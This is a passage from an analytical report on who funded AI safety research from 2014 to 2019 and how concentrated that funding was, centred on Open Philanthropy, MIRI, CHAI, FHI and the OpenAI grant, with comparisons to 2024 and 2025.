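Two grants account for most of the jumps in commitments. The $30 million grant to OpenAI was 61% of the 2017 total, and the $55 million grant to CSET was 86% of the 2019 total. Even without the OpenAI grant, the 2017 total was more than double the 2016 total, because Tallinn's gift and the cryptocurrency boom came in the same year as several multi-year grants to universities.

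The 2018 figure is low partly because records are missing. Adding the $13.4 million for FHI would raise that year's commitments from $5.7 million to $19.1 million. In 2018, Open Philanthropy also gave the researcher Carl Shulman $5 million to regrant. Some of it probably went to AI safety, but the amount is unknown.

Research groups could not grow as quickly as their donors' commitments because they had to hire people first. MIRI saved more than half of its 2017 income, and in 2019 it spent about $1.5 million more than it received in contributions. The cryptocurrency gifts of 2017 therefore helped pay for research in 2019.

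According to the 2019 charity review, MIRI had reserves of about $9.35 million in cash and pledged funding, CHAI had $4.65 million and Ought had $1.8 million. Together with GCRI and AI Impacts, they had about $16.4 million, compared with combined budgets of about $12 million for 2020. However, Ought and AI Impacts each had less than a year's budget in reserve, and some of the money pledged to the groups was for later years.

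### Later counts from grant databases

Some later estimates use funders' databases rather than recipients' budgets. One count, updated in January 2025, adds up AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and other large funds. It counts each grant in the year it was awarded, so its totals jump in years with large multi-year grants, as the commitments above do. It leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid double counting.

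This method works better for the years after 2020, when large funds supplied much of the money, than for the years before. The count leaves out most individual donations, academic grants and small funds. For 2014 to 2019, it would miss Musk's gift to FLI, Tallinn's gift to BERI and almost all of MIRI's other donors. Those gifts come to about $28.5 million, or 20% of all the commitments listed here, and about half of the total if the commitments to OpenAI and CSET are excluded.

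The count puts the median Open Philanthropy grant for AI safety at about $257,000, far below the $1.2 million median of the 19 grants in the donor tables. The two sets cover different years, and grants may have become smaller, but the gap suggests that the tables miss many small awards. Including these would increase the number of grants more than the total amount given.

In 2020, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours also used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate that effective altruism had spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. This falls between the $62.8 million that Open Philanthropy committed that year and the $28.7 million in the evenly spread series. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. All the spending estimates for 2019 above, from $13.5 million to $32.9 million, fall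 within that range.

### Low and high figures for each year

The next table gives a range for each measure, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Commitments | Grants spread evenly | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.2–2.0 | 1.2–2.0 | 1.0–1.8 |
| 2015 | 10.1–13.4 | 3.7–4.5 | 1.8–2.6 |
| 2016 | 7.8–8.5 | 5.2–5.9 | 4.1–5.3 |
| 2017 | 19.0–50.3 | 9.8–21.1 | 6.5–9.1 |
| 2018 | 5.7–19.1 | 10.9–25.4 | 9.8–16.8 |
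| 2019 | 9.2–64.2 | 11.4–36.9 | 13.5–32.9 |

For the first two measures, the low figures exclude OpenAI, CSET and the part of Musk's pledge that does not appear in FLI's award lists. The high figures include all three, except that the evenly spread series never includes that part of Musk's pledge. The high figures also include money for FHI. For 2014 to 2017, they use Farquhar's estimates of FHI's spending because dated gifts are missing, and from 2018 they use the full $13.4 million grant.

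Commitments record donors' decisions, so they show how important 2017 was and how much a single decision could change the field's prospects. They are a poor guide to the field's growth because they fell in 2016 and 2018 while the amount of research increased.

The spending estimates are the best guide to how much research was done, and the right figures to compare with the number of researchers or papers. The choice between spending and commitments matters most in 2015, when Musk's pledge made commitments at least four times as large as spending.

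The evenly spread series is best for comparing donors' support in a given year, because the spending estimates do not show whose money each group used. For the research groups other than OpenAI and CSET, the low figures are the clearest guide. By that measure, the money available roughly tripled, from $3.7 million in 2015 to $11.4 million in 2019.

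## How much of the money came from a few donors?

Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for 80% of the money that donors committed to AI safety from 2015 to 2019. With Musk and Tallinn, the share was 91%. Both figures depend heavily on the grants to OpenAI and CSET. Without those grants, Moskovitz and Tuna's share falls to 49%.

### Three measures of concentration

The top-donor share is the fraction of a year's money that came from the largest original donor, and the top-three share is the fraction from the three largest. Neither takes account of how the rest of the money was divided. The Herfindahl index, H, does this by squaring every donor's share and adding up the results:

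H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first donor's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. H is 1 if one donor gives everything and close to 0 if very many donors give small amounts. If n donors give equal amounts, each has a share of 1/n, so H is n × (1/n)² = 1/n. The inverse, 1/H, is called the effective number of donors because it is the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

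Suppose four people give a charity $60,000, $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000. The top-donor share is 60% and the top-three share is 90%. H is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, so the charity has 1/0.42, or about 2.4, effective donors. If two people had given $60,000 and $40,000 instead, the top-donor share would still be 60%, but H would be 0.52 and the number of effective donors would fall to about 1.9.

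H depends on whether small donors are counted separately or as one donor. If the last $10,000 came from 100 people who gave $100 each, they would add only 0.0001 to H, compared with 0.01 for a single donor. In general, n equal donors with a combined share of b add b²/n to H if counted separately and b² if counted as one. The choice hardly matters when b is small, but it matters a lot when the group gave most of the money.

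### The results for each year

In the annual table of commitments, Moskovitz and Tuna share a row and count as one donor because they gave through the same foundation. Musk has his own row, as does Tallinn's gift to BERI, and a fourth row combines everyone else who gave to MIRI or BERI. The next table gives two values of H, one with the fourth row counted as a single donor and one with it counted as hundreds of donors who gave equal amounts.

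| Year | Largest donor | Top-donor share | H, others as one donor | Effective donors | H, others as hundreds | Effective donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | 79% | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 2016 | Moskovitz and Tuna | 78% | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 2017 | Moskovitz and Tuna | 80% | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | Moskovitz and Tuna | 35% | 0.54 | 1.8 | 0.13 | 7.9 |
| 2019 | Moskovitz and Tuna | 98% | 0.96 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
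| 2015–2019 | Moskovitz and Tuna | 80% | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 1.5 |

One donor gave at least 78% of the money in every year except 2018, so how small donors are counted barely changes the result. Musk's share in 2015 would be 74% if it included only the $7.5 million accounted for in FLI's award lists.

Based on known gifts, the three largest donors gave at least 90% of the money in 2015, at least 82% in 2016 and at least 93% in 2017. The third-largest donor in 2017 was the anonymous person who gave MIRI $1.01 million in Ether. In 2019 the top three gave about 98%, and almost all of that came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

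In 2018 the fourth row made up 65% of the money. Treating it as one donor gives 1.8 effective donors, while dividing it equally among MIRI's 637 donors that year gives 7.9. The true number is between the two because some gifts were large. For example, a Canadian cryptocurrency investor gave $1.02 million, which was 18% of that year's commitments. Counting that investor separately and dividing the rest of the row equally among the other donors gives about six effective donors.

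Missing grants probably explain most of the apparent drop in concentration in 2018. Open Philanthropy reports recommending about $430,000 in July 2018 for Allan Dafoe's research at Oxford on the global politics of AI. Adding this grant alone raises Moskovitz and Tuna's share from 35% to 40%.

Open Philanthropy also made a much larger award to FHI that year. It committed $12,250,810 and made the rest conditional on successful hiring, according to Longterm Wiki. The award covered AI, biosecurity and FHI's broader research on humanity's future. Its largest parts supported a training programme led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, biosecurity research and FHI's Governance of AI programme. Adding the full $12.25 million to the annual table would raise the 2018 top-donor share to 79%, similar to the previous three years. Adding only 35% of it, Open Philanthropy's upper limit for the part that supported AI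 governance, would make the share 63%.

### What happens under other ways of counting?

The next table compares the top-donor share under four ways of counting.

| Top-donor share | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All commitments | 79% | 78% | 80% | 35% | 98% | 80% |
| Commitments without OpenAI and CSET | 79% | 78% | 50% | 35% | 85% | 49% |
| Grants spread over their terms | 50% | 35% | 67% | 71% | 89% | 72% |
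| Spread grants without OpenAI and CSET | 50% | 35% | 34% | 45% | 68% | 44% |

When grants are counted in the year they were committed, one donor was as dominant in 2015 and 2016 as in 2017. If the grants are instead spread over the years they covered, Musk provided half of the money available in 2015. On the same basis, the money in 2016 came in nearly equal parts from Musk (35%), Moskovitz and Tuna (32%) and the many other donors (33%). Moskovitz and Tuna's share then rose every year until it reached 89% in 2019.

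Their share rose every year even without the grants to OpenAI and CSET, from 11% in 2015 to 68% in 2019, so those two large grants cannot explain all of the increase. Open Philanthropy kept adding smaller grants before its earlier ones ended, while FLI's first round ran out and individual donations to MIRI fell from their 2017 peak.

The same four versions give these results for the five years combined. Counting the other donors as hundreds of people gives the lower value of H, and counting them as one person gives the higher value.

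| Money counted | Top-three share | H | Effective donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commitments | 91% | 0.65–0.66 | 1.5 |
| Commitments without OpenAI and CSET | 76% | 0.28–0.34 | 3.0–3.6 |
| Grants spread over their terms | 84% | 0.53–0.55 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Spread grants without OpenAI and CSET | 69% | 0.23–0.33 | 3.1–4.4 |

Removing the grants to OpenAI and CSET roughly doubles the effective number of donors. Spreading each grant over the years it covered has a smaller effect on the whole period, because it mostly moves money between years. It still lowers concentration somewhat, because $44 million of the CSET grant was for 2020 to 2023 and so falls outside the period.

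The 49% figure for the couple's share is probably too low because it leaves out FHI. Counting the full $12.25 million award to FHI would raise it to 58%, and counting 35% of the award would raise it to 52% or 53%. Counting other donors' gifts to FHI, most of them undated, would lower it again.

Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the five-year total would also fall if the field were defined more widely. Counting all donations to OpenAI as AI safety funding would add about $101 million from people and organisations other than Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna's share would then be 46%, and Musk's would rise to about 19%.

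### Donors and recipients

Concentration among donors has to be measured separately from concentration among recipients, because one donor can fund many research groups. If one person gave equal amounts to 50 laboratories, H would be 1 for donors and 0.02 for recipients.

Farquhar's estimates for 2014 put MIRI at 54% of the field's spending and FHI at 46%. H for recipients was therefore 0.54² + 0.46² = 0.50, equivalent to two equal organisations. AI Impacts counted more than 50 organisations in 2016, but most were very small. Farquhar's estimates for that year give an H equivalent to about five equal recipients, or about seven if company teams are included.

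The number of groups grew largely because FLI's first competition distributed money, most of it from one donor, Musk, to many recipients. A count of organisations would therefore make the field's support look much broader than it was.

Donor concentration probably increased from 2014 to 2016, but the evidence for 2014 is weak. The largest publicly dated gift to MIRI that year was Jed McCaleb's $104,822, about 8% of its donations. Other donors may have given more in gifts without a public date, and no breakdown by donor exists for FHI. In 2016, one couple made 78% of the recorded commitments.

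Open Philanthropy's grants went to fairly few recipients. Its 19 listed grants have an H of 0.33 by recipient, which is what equal grants to about three recipients would give. Without CSET and OpenAI, the equivalent number is about six. These figures count CHAI and BERI's work for CHAI as one recipient, and the two classes of the AI Fellowship as another. By 2019, commitments had therefore become concentrated among a few donors and a few recipients, although dozens of groups were working on AI safety.

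### How far did research groups depend on Open Philanthropy?

MIRI has the best records for measuring an organisation's dependence on Open Philanthropy. The table compares Open Philanthropy's payments with MIRI's income and spending, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Paid by Open Philanthropy | Share of MIRI's income | Equivalent share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 22% | 29% |
| 2017 | 1.25 | 21% | 59% |
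| 2018 | 1.40 | 27% | 37% |
| 2019 | 2.84 | 62% | 47% |

The 2018 and 2019 payments are estimates. The 2018 figure is MIRI's grant income minus the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution. It equals a $1.25 million instalment of the 2017 grant plus a $150,000 award for retraining people to work on AI safety, which Open Philanthropy lists among its grants to MIRI. The 2019 figure is the final $1.25 million instalment of the 2017 grant plus about $1.59 million from the new grant. According to MIRI (2020), the other $1.06 million of the new grant was due in 2020.

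Income and spending give very different results for 2017 because cryptocurrency gifts raised MIRI's income far above its spending. MIRI also received the first instalment late in the year, mainly to pay for work in 2018. Combining several years reduces these timing problems. From 2017 to 2019, Open Philanthropy paid MIRI about $5.5 million, or 46% of the $11.9 million MIRI spent. This fits Open Philanthropy's stated aim of covering about half of MIRI's annual budget.

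Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget was expected to rise after 2019. In April 2020 MIRI announced a new two-year grant of $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy. Together with the $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI described as "roughly 60%" of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave the size of the grant but didn't say how much of the budget it would cover.

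The 60% also measures dependence on a grantmaker, which differs slightly from dependence on an original donor. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide $1.46 million of the new grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the other $6,243,750. If Moskovitz and Tuna paid that amount and all of the remaining 2019 grant, they would have covered about 50% of MIRI's predicted budgets. Open Philanthropy later ended the partnership with Delo. MIRI still received the full amount but did not name the funders who replaced him.

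MIRI's other institutional funders gave much less. When it announced the Open Philanthropy grant, it also announced $300,000 from BERI and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which together would have covered about 5% of one year's predicted budget. MIRI had expected $600,000 from BERI, and the shortfall was about 4% of its budget. Losing half of Open Philanthropy's support for a year would have cut the budget by 30%.

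CHAI depended on Open Philanthropy at least as much as MIRI did. Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI, spread evenly over its term, came to $1.11 million a year, which equaled 77% of CHAI's spending in 2018 and 56% in 2019. The percentage fell because CHAI's spending grew.

CHAI also received help through BERI. Adding an even share of the two listed BERI grants to both the support for CHAI and its costs raises Open Philanthropy's share for 2019 to about 64%. The true figure may be higher, because Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)* also mentions support from January 2019 that is not in the annual table. All these percentages assume that CHAI spent the founding grant evenly over five years.

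Without separate accounts for FHI, the share of its budget that came from Open Philanthropy cannot be calculated reliably. Open Philanthropy's firm commitment of $12.25 million averages about $4.1 million a year over three years. That is more than twice the $1.8 million Farquhar forecast for all of FHI's work on AI in 2017, although the award also covered other subjects. Open Philanthropy gave another $939,263 for doctoral students, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*. Open Philanthropy was probably FHI's largest supporter by 2019, but it may not have paid for most of FHI's budget.

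The size of a grant is a poor guide to how much the recipient depends on the donor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI more than four times as much as it gave MIRI, but supplied only about 23% of the donations to OpenAI's nonprofit.

### Was the field less concentrated in 2024?

A count updated in January 2025 put AI safety funding in 2024 at $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy supplied $63.6 million (57%), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, supplied $13.2 million (12%). The three largest funders together supplied 78%. The Herfindahl index (H), a measure of concentration, was 0.36, equivalent to 2.8 funders of equal size.

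The 2024 total includes $10 million from the National Science Foundation and $12.9 million from programmes set up by AI companies, neither of which belongs in a philanthropic total. Without that money, Open Philanthropy's share rises to 72%, the top-three share to 93%, and H to 0.55. The decline from the 80% of commitments that Moskovitz and Tuna made from 2015 to 2019 is therefore smaller than it appears in the unadjusted figures.

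Moskovitz and Tuna's share for 2015 to 2019 also happens to be 72% when the earlier grants are spread over their terms. The 80% share of commitments is probably more comparable to the 2024 figure, because the 2024 count also includes multi-year grants in full when funders award them. On that comparison, concentration fell only slightly, from 80% to 72%.

Even this comparison is rough because the 2024 count groups money by grantmaker. Open Philanthropy had several donors, and some of its money reached researchers through other funders on the list. For example, it contributed $5 million to a $20 million National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that ran in 2023 and 2024. Crediting Open Philanthropy with a quarter of the NSF's 2024 money would raise its share of the original total from 57% to 59%.

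The 2024 count also leaves out most individual donors. If its method were applied to 2015–2019, Open Philanthropy would appear to have given more than 99% of the money. The top donor's true share in 2024 was therefore probably lower than the database figures suggest, but no list of individual gifts shows by how much.

Later figures also show little sign of a lasting decline. Manifund, a platform for funding individual projects, published a table of AI safety funders and the amounts they gave in 2025. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, gave $409 million of the roughly $566 million listed, or 72%. This table also groups money by grantmaker and omits most individual donors.

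## Did depending on a few donors affect the research and its independence?

Open Philanthropy's opinion of a research group affected how fast that group could grow. At MIRI the effect was limited, because other donors paid for research that Open Philanthropy doubted. Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to OpenAI when it made its largest grant of 2017, but no public evidence shows whether those ties changed the decision.

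### Karnofsky's 2012 criticism of MIRI

Holden Karnofsky judged MIRI publicly four years before Open Philanthropy gave it any money. In May 2012 he was co-executive director of GiveWell, and MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. In a post on LessWrong, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He had three main objections to its work on "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit what people want:

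- Even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. If 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before relying on it.
- The institute neglected the difference between an agent, which acts to reach a goal, and a tool, which works out the options and leaves the choice to a person. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work in the same way and would be much safer if it did.
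- The institute's scenario depended on many specific assumptions. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

He also doubted the organisation because it had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of success, and because the theft it discovered in 2009 came to 22% of that year's budget. He suspected that Peter Thiel, its best-known donor, did not share its specific views and supported it because of the Singularity Summit or a general interest in ambitious technology.

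Karnofsky concluded that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating, partly because it would give the institute a reason to improve. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of the post and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not yet been clearly answered in writing. The post became LessWrong's most upvoted article up to then, according to the Alignment Forum.

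Donations to the institute nevertheless rose by about half in 2012 and by another third in 2013. Much of the 2013 total was a gift of cryptocurrency from a new donor, Jed McCaleb, without which donations would have fallen by about a fifth. The criticism may have discouraged some supporters, but the institute's sale of the Summit at the end of 2012 could also have done so.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about the cause. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts had strong arguments against the institute but had not bothered to make them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in the field and learned that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made arguments similar to the institute's and had a much better reception than Karnofsky expected. FLI's Puerto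 Rico conference further convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

He gave this account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, where he also wrote that the organization had designed its process so that "key individuals (including myself) carry major weight" in choosing causes and grants. The field's largest source of money therefore depended partly on one person's change of mind between 2012 and 2015.

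### The 2016 review of MIRI's research

Before its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy examined five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. All five belonged to Agent Foundations, MIRI's highly theoretical main research programme. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that take too much computation to check. The fifth concerned how a computer system could reason reliably about programs similar or identical to itself.

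Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep the fifth result confidential, so only Christiano and the programme officer Daniel Dewey assessed it, after MIRI presented it to them in person. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research, and the staff and advisers then spent a day discussing it.

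The reviewers found most of the work technically difficult but unimpressive. One paper was a clear exception, and another had very mixed reviews. According to Open Philanthropy, the advisers thought the total output was roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

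MIRI had predicted this result, telling Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. The review was therefore weak evidence of whether the research was poor or outsiders needed longer to see its value. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding.

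Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It considered giving the maximum for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, so the grant could have enlarged its research team by more than half. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 instead, mainly because it had doubts about Agent Foundations.

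Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI a grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, valued having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right goals. A smaller part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy chose the amount to signal substantial support without a full endorsement.

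In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $1.25 million a year. It had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but acted after 14 months, largely because of one new review. In it, a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding wrote very positively about MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. After weighing its advisers' views, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, but it thought there was now a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It was also less worried about sending the wrong signal, because by then it had made several other AI safety grants.

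These decisions are good evidence that one funder's judgement affected the pace of research. Open Philanthropy recorded the hires that the larger 2016 grant would have paid for, and one reviewer's opinion helped to add $750,000 a year. It is less clear whether the funder also changed what MIRI studied. Open Philanthropy said that good results from MIRI's second research programme, which was closer to mainstream machine learning, could help MIRI's case for renewal. But MIRI had announced that programme in May 2016, three months before the first grant, and may have had its own reasons for starting it.

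### What MIRI's other donors made possible

MIRI could have survived without Open Philanthropy's money. In 2016 it expected $1.6–2 million from other sources, about as much as it planned to spend, and it had at least $2.4 million in reserve. MIRI said the Open Philanthropy grant and Blake Borgeson's gift would help it double its research team again if other donors kept giving at the same rate.

MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI's spending reached that level in 2018, funded mostly by other donors, including through cryptocurrency gifts in 2017. Open Philanthropy's caution in 2016 therefore seems to have delayed MIRI's growth by a year or two at most.

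MIRI also felt free to disagree with its funder in public. It published comments on the 2016 reviews, along with its earlier predictions about them. Other recipients may have kept their disagreements to themselves, but there is no record of how often they did.

Groups with few other donors were more exposed. CHAI probably relied on Open Philanthropy for more than half of its spending in 2018 and 2019, so a similar loss of confidence could have forced it to shrink. But Open Philanthropy also funded research it had doubts about, giving MIRI more than any other listed recipient except CSET and OpenAI.

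### Personal ties and the OpenAI grant

When Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, it disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These connections bore directly on the reasons for the grant. Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind as possible partners "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", two of whom worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also explained in a 2016 post on its approach to giving that every recommendation needed approval from both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna.

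Open Philanthropy discussed the OpenAI grant with several other organisations, including AI laboratories and safety groups. It did not report a review like the one it had done for MIRI, although the OpenAI grant was 60 times as large. The two decisions differed because the OpenAI grant was mainly meant to start a partnership rather than pay for particular research, but outside reviewers could still have assessed whether OpenAI was the right partner.

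Benjamin Ross Hoffman's criticism in April 2017 was about public endorsement. In the comments below his post, he said he feared that a year later, a donor new to AI safety would see that Open Philanthropy supported OpenAI, MIRI and other safety groups, and that none of them had spoken out about OpenAI's problems. The donor might take this for a consensus of independent experts, even though the groups all had the same funder. Hoffman was predicting how concentrated funding could mislead people, and did not show that any group had stayed silent to protect its funding.

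A commenter who was friends with one of the people connecting the two organisations suggested more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice anyway, and taken a donation so that it could more easily refuse board seats to others. Or perhaps no other group could have used $30 million. Hoffman replied that the second explanation contradicted Open Philanthropy's account, in which the partnership mattered more than the money.

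Later critics objected to the personal ties and argued that Open Philanthropy should have required staff with conflicts of interest to recuse themselves, as some other foundations do. They also noted that Dario and Daniela Amodei both rose to vice-president at OpenAI after the grant. The promotions do not show that the grant helped either of them, since Dario was already a prominent AI researcher.

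A year before the OpenAI grant, Karnofsky had defended the general policy of letting people with personal ties to staff take part in grant decisions. He accepted that these ties greatly increased the risk of bias. But he argued that hits-based giving depended on finding a few outstanding grants, and that the people best able to find them often shared Open Philanthropy's values and knew its staff. If he asked his friends to stay out of decisions, he would lose some of the advice he valued most.

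He listed several precautions. Staff had to tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for the best opposing arguments and consider how a relationship might distort their view. They also had to consult colleagues without such ties and, where practical, understand the main issues for themselves. These steps could reduce bias, but the staff with the relationships had to carry out most of the steps themselves.

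In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI announcement, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing personal relationships between its staff and grant recipients, and it removed most earlier disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and recipients. Grant investigators still had to report relationships internally, and decision-makers considered them before approving a grant. However, outsiders could no longer check whether recipients with personal ties received larger grants or easier reviews.

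Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI is some evidence against simple favouritism. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff were part of the effective altruism community, and it considered MIRI part of that community too, but it still published a harsh assessment of MIRI's research. It asked for papers by newer MIRI employees partly to avoid a conflict of interest, because Christiano had worked with MIRI on some of the older research.

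Open Philanthropy listed shared values among its reasons for both its 2016 and 2017 grants to MIRI. By late 2016, Karnofsky also believed that one of the best things a philanthropist could do was to support people and communities who deeply shared the philanthropist's goals. A researcher with equally good ideas but a different outlook would have lacked this advantage, even if nobody at Open Philanthropy was friends with any of the applicants.

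### Did the field lack money or people?

Applicants to FLI's competitions asked for about 17 times the money available in the first round and 23 times in the second. These figures exaggerate the shortage because they include weak proposals. In 2015, Open Philanthropy needed to add only 20% to FLI's $6 million to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group. However, the small budgets may have kept some good laboratories from applying.

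From 2017 to 2019, many people in the field came to believe that it lacked qualified researchers more than money. The position of the main funder, Open Philanthropy, in late 2016 helps explain why. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy would complete investigations of more than $100 million in grants that year across all its causes. This was still well below its budget of 5% of available capital. He had not yet seen many opportunities to fund AI safety, though he could imagine billions of dollars' worth if transformative AI began to look imminent.

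So few people had the right background to judge MIRI's research that Open Philanthropy could recruit only one outside reviewer for one of MIRI's four papers. Its later retraining grant to MIRI funded stipends and guidance for programmers considering a move into AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*.

A funder's unspent money is only weak evidence that qualified people were scarce, because the number of good opportunities depends partly on the funder's standards. In 2016 MIRI said it could hire more researchers, and Open Philanthropy chose not to fund them. Open Philanthropy saw a shortage of convincing research where MIRI saw a shortage of money, and they could reasonably disagree about which was holding the field back.

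MIRI's accounts suggest that the limit changed over time. After the 2017 gifts, it had money to spare but needed to find people to hire. By 2019 it was spending well above the $3–4 million a year that Soares had named, and drawing on its savings. Money also affected hiring, because researchers are more willing to leave secure jobs for a group that can pay them for several years.

Smaller groups with small reserves, such as Ought and AI Impacts, could be short of money even when the field as a whole had plenty, so access to the few large donors mattered more to them than the field's total funding.

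### How much of a budget should one funder pay?

Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of the OpenAI grant that it was often hesitant to provide too high a proportion of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding, since OpenAI had other large donors, but less comfortable with its share at other AI safety groups. From 2017, it aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget.

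One reason for such limits was that other donors had little reason to give if a large funder would always fill whatever gap remained. If a charity needs $1 million and another donor gives $100,000, the funder gives $100,000 less and the charity still ends up with $1 million. If the funder instead commits $500,000 whatever anyone else does, the $100,000 adds to the charity's budget.

Karnofsky called this approach "splitting" and favoured it as the default in difficult cases. Its weakness is that a good charity may get too little money if no other donors appear. In our example, the charity would have only $600,000.

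There is little sign that Open Philanthropy drove away MIRI's other supporters at first. Ordinary donations rose slightly in 2017 and 2018 as Open Philanthropy's grants grew. Donations from other sources then fell sharply in 2019, as Open Philanthropy's payments rose. Some supporters may have decided that MIRI no longer needed their money, but there were other likely causes, such as the loss of matching money. The fall also increased Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's funding, so the timing alone cannot show whether the fall or the larger share came first.

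A dominant funder can also harm a field by changing its mind. Karnofsky promised that if his views on a cause changed, he would reduce support slowly, for example by holding it steady for a time and then cutting it on a schedule. He wanted to honour implicit commitments as well as written ones, so that recipients could plan. This statement of intent went untested in AI before 2020 because the programme's grants were growing.

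Concentration had advantages. Open Philanthropy needed only two people to approve a grant, so it could act without first getting many donors to agree. It could promise CHAI and CSET money for five years, which a group of small donors could hardly have done. It could also pay for expert advice. Few of MIRI's individual supporters could have commissioned eight outside reviews or spent 100 hours studying the research.

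Karnofsky thought decisions by large groups tended to be defensible but rarely outstanding. He preferred a world in which individuals pursued ideas that excited them, and the better ideas gained support as their value became clear. This reasoning supports letting a few well-informed people decide each grant, but it also supports having many independent donors, since one donor can fund an idea that another rejects.

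MIRI's history supports the second argument. In 2012 Karnofsky thought it should have less money, but other donors kept paying for its work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with playing an important part in drawing attention to the problem of giving AI the right goals, and with helping other researchers and organisations get started. If Karnofsky had controlled most of the field's money in 2012, MIRI would probably have had to shrink just as other people were beginning to take its subject seriously.
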